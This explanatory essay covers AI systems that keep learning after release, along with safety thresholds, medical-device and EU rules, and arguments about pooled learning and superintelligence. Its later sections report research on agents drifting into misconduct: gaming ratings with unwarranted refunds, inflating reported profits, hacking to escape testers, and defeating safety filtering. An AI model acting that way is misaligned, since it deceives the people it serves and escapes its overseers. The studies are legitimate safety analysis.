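The alternative is to base the threshold on what a system can achieve with a stated amount of experience. The rule might require strong safeguards for a system that could solve 60 of the problems after eight weeks of full-time practice, using the books and equipment of an ordinary laboratory. The Pupil would then need them on the day of release, since it would score 69 after eight weeks. A fixed model with the same starting score would not, unless its notes raised its score to 60. If the practice period were two weeks, the Pupil would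 score 46 and would not need the safeguards. So the rule has to state the practice period, and it would make sense to choose one at least as long as the time between evaluations plus the time a company needs to add safeguards.

OpenAI has already done something like this for a model whose weights it planned to publish. Since anyone can fine-tune such a model, its skill on release day is a poor measure of the risk. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained the company's gpt-oss model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, which was below the High threshold, and this helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. The training was limited to what OpenAI's own specialists could manage before release. A learner would differ mainly in that it would improve in the ordinary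 course of its work, without an attacker having to train it.

### The cost of testing what a system could become

Testing a system for eight weeks delays its release by eight weeks, and the developer's rivals may not wait. Testers would therefore want to measure its progress for a short time and extrapolate. In the example, the Pupil scores 35 at the start, 41 after one week and 46.4 after two. The gains are 6 and 5.4, so the second is nine-tenths of the first, which gives the correct ceiling of 35 + 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 95. But if bad luck lowered the third score to 45, the gains would be 6 and 4, and the same calculation would give a ceiling of 53. The testers would conclude that the Pupil could never reach 60. Because an error of 1.4 problems in a hundred would reverse the conclusion, extrapolation needs many measurements or a wide margin.

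Teaching a system dangerous skills to measure how quickly it learns them is also undesirable. Testers could instead teach it a harmless laboratory technique of similar difficulty and assume that it would learn a dangerous one at the same speed. That assumption seems reasonable for skills that use the same equipment and reasoning, but it could be wrong.

The strongest objection is that a long enough budget would put nearly every capable learner over every threshold on release. A bright biology student could learn to do many dangerous things in eight years, and universities don't put guards on biology students. With a budget that long, a company would have to protect a bookkeeping assistant as if it were a weapons expert. A short budget avoids this but misses slower learners. The two kinds of threshold therefore work best together, with a short budget on release day and repeated tests of present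 skill afterwards. A company could also make the budget a condition of sale, limiting the laboratory hours and materials a copy may have before someone tests it again. Medical device regulators have faced a milder form of this problem in approving products that may keep changing.

### Ignorance as a safeguard

The learner's ignorance could also be an advantage. If a system has to study biology before it can help anyone make a weapon, perhaps its developer can keep it from ever studying the dangerous parts.

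O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on fixed models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, removing text about biological threats from the training data of some of them. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in the more careful version a second program then identified which of these were dangerous. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required. The filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered ones on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well on general tests.

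The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training tend to fail after a little of this, because they only hide knowledge that is still in the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood. Further training could still restore some of what the filter had kept out, but only slowly.

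Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was much easier. A filtered model could use a relevant passage to answer, as it could with any other passage. Circuit breaking, a separate safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with a dangerous subject, helped against this. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text, they got past every defence they had tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

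Filtering therefore protects well against people who have a model's weights but little relevant text. It is less useful against someone with the right documents, or for a model that can search the web. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in. Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiments removed only about a third of a model's above-chance performance on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

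Filtering looks weakest for the kind of system that Sutskever described. The filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, which is about 225 million words, or twice what the child in the earlier estimate hears and reads in fifteen years. They lasted that long partly because fine-tuning is an inefficient way to learn. A student who wanted the same knowledge would read a few textbooks and some papers, perhaps a million words. If a system learned as efficiently as that student, filtering might fail after one or two million tokens.

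The developer could still control what the system reads after release. A company might let it study accounting and law, keep certain journals away from it, and check its notes for material on pathogens. These controls are practical for a bookkeeper that works with one firm's files, but hard for a laboratory assistant whose employer needs it to read the journals. Notes are also easier to inspect than changes in weights. If a system learns by changing its weights, as SSI's model is rumoured to do, the company can find out what it has learned only by testing it.

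## Medical devices and EU law: approving a system that goes on learning

Medical device regulators already deal with products that change after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most devices with any real risk may go on sale, and a maker generally has to apply again if it later changes its device significantly. This process suits a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for ten years, better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. The FDA and the European Union have both made exceptions for AI that changes after approval. These rules have legal force, unlike the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, but they were written mostly for systems with a single job.

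### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA's exception is the predetermined change control plan. A maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both together. If it authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes described there without applying again for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024, asks for three things:

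- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- the method it will use to develop, test and introduce them;
- an assessment of their impact, including any new risks.

Suppose the device finds wrist fractures in X-rays, and the maker plans to retrain its software for a new brand of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least 90 per cent of the fractures in 500 X-rays it was not trained on. The impact assessment would cover risks such as the new version doing worse on older scanners. If the retrained software finds only 88 per cent, the maker can't release it under the plan.

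The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device generally has to keep its intended use. The maker could not use its plan to turn the fracture detector into a detector of lung cancer. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application, and a change to the plan itself usually does too. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the FDA supplies a flowchart for deciding which changes need a new application.

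An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and, in its 2021 action plan for AI in medical devices, highlighted the maker's change control plan for future modifications. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients. The pictures were good enough to judge the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8 per cent of cases. The maker can test a retrained version in the same way because the software's job stays the same.

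A plan may also cover changes that the software makes automatically or that differ from one hospital to another, but the maker still has to describe them beforehand.

### The EU's rules on systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) covers systems that go on learning, since Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its rules on learning apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety check (Annex I), and AI for certain uses in eight areas, including education, recruitment and law enforcement (Annex III).

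Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, normally the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

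Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. In Recital 128, which explains this exception, learning means "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

Article 15(4) of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concerns feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. For example, a recruitment assistant might learn from how its recommended applicants turn out. If it wrongly marks down people who took time off to raise children, the firm will hire few of them, and the assistant will get few examples of them doing the job well that could correct its error. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, perhaps by having the assistant shortlist a few applicants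 at random.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties.

| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4) | Feedback loops | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Article 25 | Who becomes the provider of a changed system | The same two dates |
| Article 43(4) | New assessment after a substantial modification | 2 August 2026 |
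| Articles 53 and 55 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, but 2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then |

Article 43 kept its original date because the amendment postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 43 is in the fifth. It has little effect so far because the requirements that an assessment checks were postponed.

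### Whether a developer could list what the learner will learn

The kind of AI that Sutskever compares to a fifteen-year-old would be awkward for both regulators, because people would buy it for skills it doesn't have yet, including some its developer may not have thought of.

The developer can list the skills the system will learn if the buyer's purpose is narrow. For a group of hospitals that wants the learner to read X-rays, the developer could name ten skills, starting with wrist fractures, and set a test for each. The learner could study in any way it liked, but it could not use a skill on patients until it had passed the test for that skill. Such a plan might satisfy the FDA, but a plan to learn every job in a hospital surely would not.

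Continued learning makes a system harder to test. If a copy that isn't yet good enough has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck and takes a new test every week without improving, its chance of passing at least once in ten weeks is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). The plan would have to limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark. Each attempt would also need fresh X-rays, since a system that learns from everything may remember the ones it has already seen. If copies in 200 hospitals learned separately, the developer would need to test each copy on ten skills, requiring at least 2,000 tests.

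The EU's exception seems to cover getting better at a task more easily than learning a new one, because a system that "adapts how functions are carried out" already has those functions. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer whose AI ranks outside applicants for jobs in its shops. The retailer gives the AI data on existing employees so that it can also assess them for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial conformity assessment anticipated them.

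He also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. The fifteen-year-old's developer would be tempted to define it very broadly, to cover a system that learns office work, but would then have to show that the system met the requirements for jobs it couldn't do yet. The developer could not sensibly declare how accurately the system ranks applicants if it had never ranked any. At most, the developer could promise that the system would not start ranking them before passing a stated test.

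### Who answers for what it learned at a customer's firm

Suppose a firm with twenty employees buys the Pupil, a system that can learn any job about as fast as a new recruit, to do its bookkeeping. Bookkeeping isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. After six months, the owner asks the system to rank the applicants for a warehouse job, and it learns to do this well. Recruitment is on the list, so under Article 25(1)(c) the firm has probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

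Under Article 25(2), the original developer then stops being the provider of that particular system but must still help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, which gives developers a reason to say so in their terms. The new provider would then have to assess the system without the developer's help, and might not be able to see its weights.

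The developer might still be responsible. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes what its provider says in advertisements. If the developer advertised a system that could learn any office job, a court might decide that the system's intended purpose included recruitment. The system would then have been high-risk from the start, with the developer as its provider.

Both readings assume that somebody decided on the new purpose. Schnurr describes offices where staff first use a general assistant to summarise CVs and later use it to compare the candidates. He also considers AI agents that take on a high-risk task by themselves as part of a larger job. He thinks Article 25 fits such agents badly and wants the Commission to explain who is responsible. The fifteen-year-old would raise this problem often, because it is supposed to notice what its employer needs done and learn to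 do it.

A separate test applies to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) set out when someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes it does when the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider then has to document only the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

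A customer teaching the Pupil would never come near that limit. Suppose the original training took 10^25 arithmetic operations, which puts the limit of a third at about 3.3 × 10^24. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with a trillion weights that learned from 20 million tokens, about as much as a person could read in half a year of full-time work, would use 1.2 × 10^20 operations. That is about one part in 28,000 of the limit, even if the model had learned a whole profession from those tokens. The test makes sense for fine-tuning by today's methods, where a large change in ability usually takes a lot of computing, but it works badly for an efficient learner, which by definition needs little.

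The same difficulty affects whether the law treats the learner as a general-purpose model. The Commission's rough criterion is 10^23 training operations. A trillion-weight model trained on only the 110 million words that a fifteen-year-old has heard and read would use about 9 × 10^20, less than a hundredth of that. The Commission can still classify such a model as general-purpose based on its capabilities, but it would first have to notice the model.

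The position is simpler if the developer trains the model itself. The law firm Orrick (2025), in *EU Commission*, notes that any later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's life. A developer whose servers updated the Pupil's weights after each working day would probably remain the model's provider and have to keep its documentation up to date, which would include describing what the model had learned from thousands of customers' private files.

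### When it would need a fresh assessment

Under both sets of rules, a learner can improve a great deal without a new assessment as long as it stays within what its maker foresaw. But small changes can add up. Suppose a recruitment assistant shortlists men and women at the same rate when its provider first assesses it, and the provider allows each monthly update to change the gap between the two rates by up to one percentage point. If the gap grows by half a point a month, every update stays within the limit, but after eighteen months the gap is nine points.

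Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office could periodically check whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. He weighs this against the cost to companies and wants routine updates left alone. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the checks would add to those companies' burden. A cheaper remedy would be to compare each version with the one the provider first assessed, rather than with the previous version.

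A change in one system can also affect products that nobody has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise the alarm on the ward. If the first becomes more accurate for elderly patients, the second starts receiving estimates unlike those its maker tested it with, and may miss some emergencies. A system that improved every week could cause this problem every week.

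Another gap could let a system that goes on learning avoid assessment for years. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems on sale before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could start selling a learning recruitment assistant in November 2027, a month before the rules for Annex III systems apply. By 2030 the assistant might be judging applicants quite differently, yet the company could argue that its design, including the way it learns, was the same. Regulators could answer that changing the weights changes the design. Among systems on sale before the relevant date, only those intended for public authorities have a firm deadline to comply, 2 August 2030.

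### Licensing a doctor

Society already approves learners when it licenses doctors. In Britain, a medical graduate works under supervision for a year before full registration, and her seniors let her do more as they come to trust her. Afterwards the General Medical Council normally renews her licence every five years, based on regular appraisals. Nobody lists in advance what she will learn, or examines her again each time she learns to use a new drug.

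This is a better model for the fifteen-year-old than a list of changes. A regulator could let it study freely, examine it before it took up each regulated job, require supervision at first and check it again at fixed intervals. The regulator would then know when to reassess it, and would not have to treat learning as a defect that needed an exception.

But we learn less from an AI's exam result than from a person's, as Chollet argued. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored more than 20 points above the pass mark on questions from the American medical licensing exam, but they did not conclude that it was ready to work on a ward. Examiners can leave a lot untested in a medical graduate because she has spent years with patients and teachers, and they trust her to ask for help when a case is beyond her. They would have to test an AI directly for what she learned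 in those years and for whether it asks for help when it needs to.

Supervision is also harder to arrange. A senior doctor can discuss most of the twenty patients a junior sees in a day. If an AI saw 2,000 patients a day, reviewing a tenth of them for ten minutes each would take 33 hours, or a day's work for about four doctors.

The comparison with a doctor fails most clearly on responsibility. A doctor is responsible for how she uses what she has learned and can lose her licence, though her employer may also have to pay damages. Nobody needs to decide whether her medical school or her hospital is the provider of her skills. An AI can't pay damages or worry about its career, so the law has to make either the developer or the customer responsible, but the developer may not know what the system learned while working for the customer, and the customer may not understand how it learns.

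One advantage an AI has over a doctor is that its developer can stop it learning once it has passed. Every copy would then be the system the examiners tested, and the ordinary rules for fixed products would work. A hospital might gladly accept a fixed system for reading X-rays. A firm that bought an AI bookkeeper to get to know its suppliers would not, because the system would have stopped being the Pupil and become a small version of the Expert.

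## Copies that pool what they learn: an argument for fast superintelligence

A doctor can teach her juniors only some of what she has learned, but an AI developer might be able to collect what copies of its model learn at different firms and put it all into one model. Patel thinks such a model could become a superintelligence soon after release. He sketched the argument in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast and put it to Sutskever that November.

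### Patel's argument and Sutskever's answer

In steps, the argument Patel put to Sutskever is:

1. A developer builds a system that learns a job as well as a person does.
2. Many copies of it work in different jobs at the same time, and each copy learns its own job.
3. The developer can combine what the copies learn in a single model, which people can't do with their minds.
4. That model can therefore do every job in the economy, which no person can, although nobody has improved the way it learns.

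Sutskever did not dispute any of these steps. He said very fast change was possible once such systems were in wide use, but it was hard to know how fast, because the world is "really big" and its parts move at different speeds. When Patel called the situation precarious, Sutskever said he now cared more about releasing AI incrementally and in advance, since people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He expects developers to create several such systems at roughly the same time. He would like somebody to cap the power of the strongest ones, though he isn't sure how.

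None of this answers the argument. If several developers reach the first step together, there will be several pooled models instead of one. Sutskever's remark about speed is more useful, because learning some jobs requires waiting for real-world results.

He also doubted that a developer would gain much from a million copies of himself, because research needs people who think differently. This is a good reason to expect little from identical copies working on the same problem, but it matters less for copies in different jobs, which would have different experiences.

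### A thousand occupations in six months

Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each takes six months to learn, like the Pupil's office jobs. One copy would need 500 years to learn them all, but 1,000 copies could learn one each in six months.

| After six months | Jobs that any one model can do |
|---|---|
| One copy, learning jobs in turn | 1 |
| 1,000 copies, not combined | 1 |
| 1,000 copies, combined without loss | 1,000 |

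Without the step that combines what the copies learn, the developer has 1,000 competent workers with one occupation each, as many as any large town has. The combined model can do more jobs than anyone could learn, since a person who changed occupation every six months for 45 years would learn only 90.

Even the combined model would only be as good as a competent recruit at each job. It would have superhuman breadth, but not the superhuman skill that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. To beat the best accountants, it would need more experience than they have. The developer could get this by putting 100 copies into every occupation for six months, which would give the model 50 years of experience in each.

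The value of those 50 years depends on how much the copies' experiences overlap. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Suppose each doubling of pooled experience removes a fifth of a system's mistakes. If one copy makes 100 mistakes in a given amount of work, pooling the experience of 100 copies cuts the number to 23, and pooling that of 1,000 copies cuts it to 11. The first hundred copies therefore account for most of the improvement, and a developer would not need millions of customers to build a model better than most professionals.

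Computing power could be another limit. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, warned that the process might be slow if efficient learning takes a lot of computing. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs of 10^27 operations soon. If a lifetime means thirty years, six months of learning takes 5 × 10^21 operations, and 1,000 copies would need 5 × 10^24, which is half a per cent of such a run. Learners that used 1,000 times as much computing as a brain would need five such runs, which would be expensive but possible.

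### How this differs from an intelligence explosion

The older argument for sudden superintelligence is that AI could improve AI. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

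Bostrom gave the idea a rough formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An intelligence explosion can happen when the system supplies most of the effort, because each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next. Suppose a system at level 100 gains 10 points in a month. If the effort grows with the system's level and recalcitrance stays the same, the system gains 11 points the next month and 12.1 the month after, and its level doubles in a little over seven months. If recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort, the gain stays at 10 points a month.

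In Patel's argument, the model accumulates skills but its way of learning stays the same. Its progress should therefore slow once its copies have little left to learn, whereas Good's argument sets no such limit. Patel's argument also doesn't require any copy to be good at AI research, but copies could learn that job too, so the two processes could happen together.

Patel doubts that automated researchers without a human-like ability to learn could start an intelligence explosion by themselves. They would have to work out how to build something people have been trying to build for most of a century, while lacking "the basic learning capabilities that children have". This may underrate them, because AI systems have already become very good at mathematics and programming, two of the main skills that AI research requires, without learning as children do.

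### Byrnes's sudden learner

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to arrive more suddenly than Patel does ("foom" is slang for a jump to superintelligence). Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He expects somebody to find a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. He argues that a fairly simple one exists because the cortex is roughly uniform and the brain's whole design fits into a small genome, yet that design has produced farming, computers and rockets.

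Byrnes guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, researchers will need only another 0 to 30 person-years to reach superintelligence. He puts the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at two years at most, and possibly close to zero. Training a system from scratch to the level of an adult might take a couple of weeks, and he thinks something like one gaming graphics card might be enough computing power.

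Byrnes also sees superintelligence as a learner, and says AGI is about not knowing things and being able to work them out. He imagines a million fast, improved copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, none of which has ever heard of cryptocurrency. After a day of reading and trying out the code, which would be months or years of thinking at their speed, they would understand it better than any expert. Byrnes lists merging what the copies learn as one of several advantages, along with speed and size, so his conclusion doesn't depend on merging as Patel's does.

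Byrnes expects few warning signs because this kind of AI would be of little use at first. Language models become useful early because they begin by imitating human text, whereas his learner would have to work everything out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Until it was nearly as capable as a person, language models would do the same work better, so few people would use it or worry about it. Developers would also have little reason to sell an early version, since they would need little money for computing and could quickly improve the system instead. Byrnes therefore thinks superintelligence may well appear before any such system has been on sale.

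The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that the step from weak to strong is short. Byrnes's figures are guesses, as he admits. AlphaZero supports him in one way, since in 2017 it overtook the strongest chess program after about four hours of training. But it could play millions of games against itself and see the exact result of each. Nobody can simulate a tax audit or a patient's recovery that well. Cryptocurrency is an easy example because the documents are public and a learner can run a program and see at once whether it works.

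Byrnes also argues that language models cannot go far beyond existing human knowledge because they learn mainly by imitation. That argument looks less convincing than it did in 2025, now that Pachocki credits OpenAI's models with groundbreaking results in mathematics. A better kind of learner is still possible, but it would face stronger competition and perhaps closer scrutiny.

### Whether a developer can merge what copies learn

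Developers already merge models on a small scale, by training copies of one model in different specialities and then combining them. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, describes combining seven specialists this way.

The method that takes the least compute is to average the copies' weights, which is possible because all the copies started from the same ones. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight fine-tuned models at a time using five methods of this type. With most of the methods, scores typically fell 10 to 25 per cent below those of the specialists. The losses varied widely by task. With one model, accuracy at judging whether a film review was favourable fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 per cent, while accuracy on a test of ambiguous pronouns fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent. The researchers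 argue that there is a mathematical limit to how well averaging can work, and that the limit is stricter the more differently the specialists represent their tasks internally.

*Model Merging* (2026) adds that models become harder to merge the longer they specialise, which is a problem for copies that have spent six months in different jobs. However, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that merged models often beat the best single fine-tuned one. But it measured general ability, and a firm that needs its lifts repaired depends on specialised skill.

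Distillation works better. The student, the model that will combine the skills, writes an answer to a practice question. For each word, the training program calculates how likely the specialist in that subject would have been to write it, then shifts the student's weights towards the specialist's choices. In Patel's version of pooling, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge, copies go out to work and bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model, which distils it in batches.

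Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested this with six specialists in subjects such as general reasoning and business tasks. They measured how much of the specialists' improvement over the original model survived:

share kept = (merged score − original score) ÷ (specialists' score − original score)

The last column of the table applies their results to the job example. This assumes that a copy's skill grows steadily over 26 weeks and that the same shares would hold for jobs.

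| Method | Share of the gain kept | Weeks of job experience kept, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of weights | 24.1% | 6 |
| Best method of merging weights | 42.3% | 11 |
| Plain distillation | 30.0% | 8 |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 97.0% | 25 |

Patel's conclusion would hold almost entirely with the full method, but plain averaging would produce a model with about six weeks' experience in each of a thousand jobs. No person has ever had that range of experience, but few employers would trust such a model with their accounts.

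Six specialists are far fewer than 1,000. They had also changed less than a worker does in six months, since they scored only 3.6 points above the original model on average (73.7 against 70.1). Repairing one skill also slightly weakened others. The last stage of training raised general reasoning from 76.8 to 78.9 but lowered business understanding from 81.7 to 80.9.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, found a more mundane cause of lost skills. When they merged specialists in maths, programming and following instructions into one student model, plain distillation kept only 35.6 per cent of the specialists' gain. Following instructions made up 20.3 per cent of the practice questions but less than 1 per cent of the text the student learned from, because its answers are short. The student therefore learned mostly from the specialists with long answers. Correcting this and two related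 problems raised the share of the gain kept to 83.4 per cent. Copies that pool what they learn in different jobs would have the same problem, since a copy working as a lawyer writes far more than one operating a crane.

Distillation also needs suitable practice material. Liang and colleagues mostly chose questions that the specialist answered correctly and the original model did not, which requires knowing the right answers. Those are easy to get in maths but hard to get for much of what people learn at work, such as how to calm an angry customer.

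A developer could avoid merging weights by having each copy write a handbook. If the handbooks averaged 10,000 tokens, 1,000 of them would total 10 million, too many for a model to read at once, but it would need only the one for its current job. Nothing in one handbook would damage another, but each would leave out whatever its writer couldn't put into words. Copies can therefore already pool what they learn about the parts of a job that can be written down, but it is still uncertain whether they can pool the rest.

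### Slow feedback and unwilling firms

Extra copies give a developer more experience, but they don't shorten the wait for results. A thousand copies at a thousand vineyards would see more harvests in a year than any winegrower sees in a lifetime, but they would still have to wait ten years to find out how the wine had aged.

This probably limits how far the pooled model could surpass people more than whether it could match them. Winegrowers start making decent wine long before they have tasted the results of ten years in the cellar, because they learn from older colleagues and books. A copy could learn from the same sources and from the records of a hundred vineyards. But where nobody has recorded the outcomes, the model would have to wait for them, as people do.

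The firms that employ the copies might also refuse to share what the copies learn. A law firm can't let its assistant carry clients' secrets to a rival, and many companies would object to training their competitors' software. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data that business customers sent through its programming interface unless they opted in. But the pool would lose almost nothing if the withheld skill were of little use to anyone else. Patel's example is a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, given how her laboratory prepares slides.

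The pool would lose more if firms kept methods, such as a better way to plan repairs, to themselves. But it doesn't need every firm. If each firm has a one in twenty chance of agreeing to share, and a developer asks 100 firms in an occupation, the chance that at least one agrees is over 99 per cent (1 − 0.95^100). One firm is enough for the copies to learn the job, though not to gather 50 years of experience in it. And a developer needs nobody's permission to pool what copies learn in its own offices, where they would mostly do programming and AI research.

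### What warning there would be

A system that is dangerous because it learns quickly is dangerous before it does anything impressive, as with the Pupil that passed its biology test on release day. Pooling also makes later tests less reliable, because skills that are harmless in separate copies can be dangerous together. One copy might learn to grow viruses at a vaccine maker, another might learn which suppliers ask no questions at a purchasing department, and a third might learn to break into computers at a security firm. Each copy could pass a test of its own skills. The merged model would have all three skills as soon as the developer finished merging, and the developer could send it to every customer that night.

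The opposing view is that everybody would see the AI while it was still learning. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel expected "lots of heads up", because companies release new abilities as soon as they can and the first version of continual learning will work badly. A commenter on the essay who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, described similar intermediate steps, with developers fine-tuning a model on new workplace data every week and eventually every day. Sutskever predicted that companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI started to feel powerful.

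A regulator could also interrupt the learning by requiring tests of each merged model before the developer releases it, because merging is a deliberate step that the developer takes on its own computers. If a test went badly, the developer could go back to the previous weights. This assumes that the system would still accept correction after months of learning.

But people may watch these systems learn on the job and not be alarmed, because a bookkeeping assistant that makes fewer mistakes every month is what the customer paid for. Regulators would have to decide in advance how fast a system may learn, or how many occupations one model may combine, before they require a pause.

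Byrnes would add that the apprenticeship may take place inside a laboratory and last only weeks. He thinks even a careful group with a large lead could slow things down by months at best.

Whether outsiders would see the system learning depends largely on where it can get its experience. To learn bookkeeping or lift repair, it needs customers, who will notice how well it is doing. But it can practise programming, mathematics and computer hacking on its developer's own machines and get quick, clear results, so it could become very good at them before it had any customers. It would also need programming and mathematics to improve its own design, and hacking could help it escape the people testing it.

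## Whether a system's values survive what it learns after release

Going back to an earlier version of a model helps only if somebody notices that the newer one has changed for the worse, and learning can change a model's aims as well as its skills. Making an AI's aims match those its developer intended is called the alignment problem. Tests before release examine the Pupil before it has learned on the job, while its customers mostly use it after months of work. The retesting that safety frameworks already require would catch some changes, but companies designed most of those tests to find dangerous skills, not altered aims.

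### Beliefs that change how a system applies its rules

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argued that a lasting memory is enough to create this problem, even if the weights never change. Most of what an agent learns only helps it pursue the aims it already has, but some beliefs change what those aims require. One of his examples is a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killing animals. An AI meant to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might likewise conclude that "people" includes some animals or other AIs. Once it saves that conclusion, it will apply the same rule differently, and a tester who only asked whether it still accepted the rule would not detect the change.

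An agent can also infer a new goal from experience, as when a child discovers that lying gets them what they want. Suppose the Pupil keeps a small firm's books and notes, correctly, that the owner is happiest when profits look high. The note seems harmless, but the Pupil could gradually come to treat high reported profits as the purpose of the job, though nobody gave it that goal, and put off recording a December bill until January.

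Memory also makes rare events more important. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes an AI that at first only occasionally schemes, or secretly works against its developers, but becomes a consistent schemer through what it writes in its long-term memory. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a harmful conclusion on each task. Without memory, the conclusion disappears when the task ends. If the model saves each such conclusion to memory, it has a 63 per cent chance of having saved at least one after 1,000 tasks (1 − 0.999^1000), and that conclusion can affect every later task.

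Ideally, a system would learn facts and skills but nothing that affects its values. Herd thinks this would be difficult, because the two are hard to separate. A bookkeeper, for example, has to learn which of the firm's rules the owner cares about and which everybody ignores. In April 2025 he had little evidence that memory had changed any model's values, apart from what he called noisy reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. But he pointed out that researchers could already test for such changes in simple agents in simulated environments.

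### Agents that learned from harmless work

Several groups have since run such tests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary programming problems and let it write down strategies that had worked. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code beforehand. With access to its own strategies, and with its weights unchanged, it refused only 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

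They also tested whether agents infer bad goals from experience. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The seven models repeated what had worked before, at the expense of the user or the firm, in an average of 71.8 per cent of cases. Without the histories, none of them did. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the figure doesn't show how often such histories would arise in real jobs.

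A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service comes closer to a real job. The agent behaved consistently for the first fifty rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. By the sixtieth round its safety had declined sharply.

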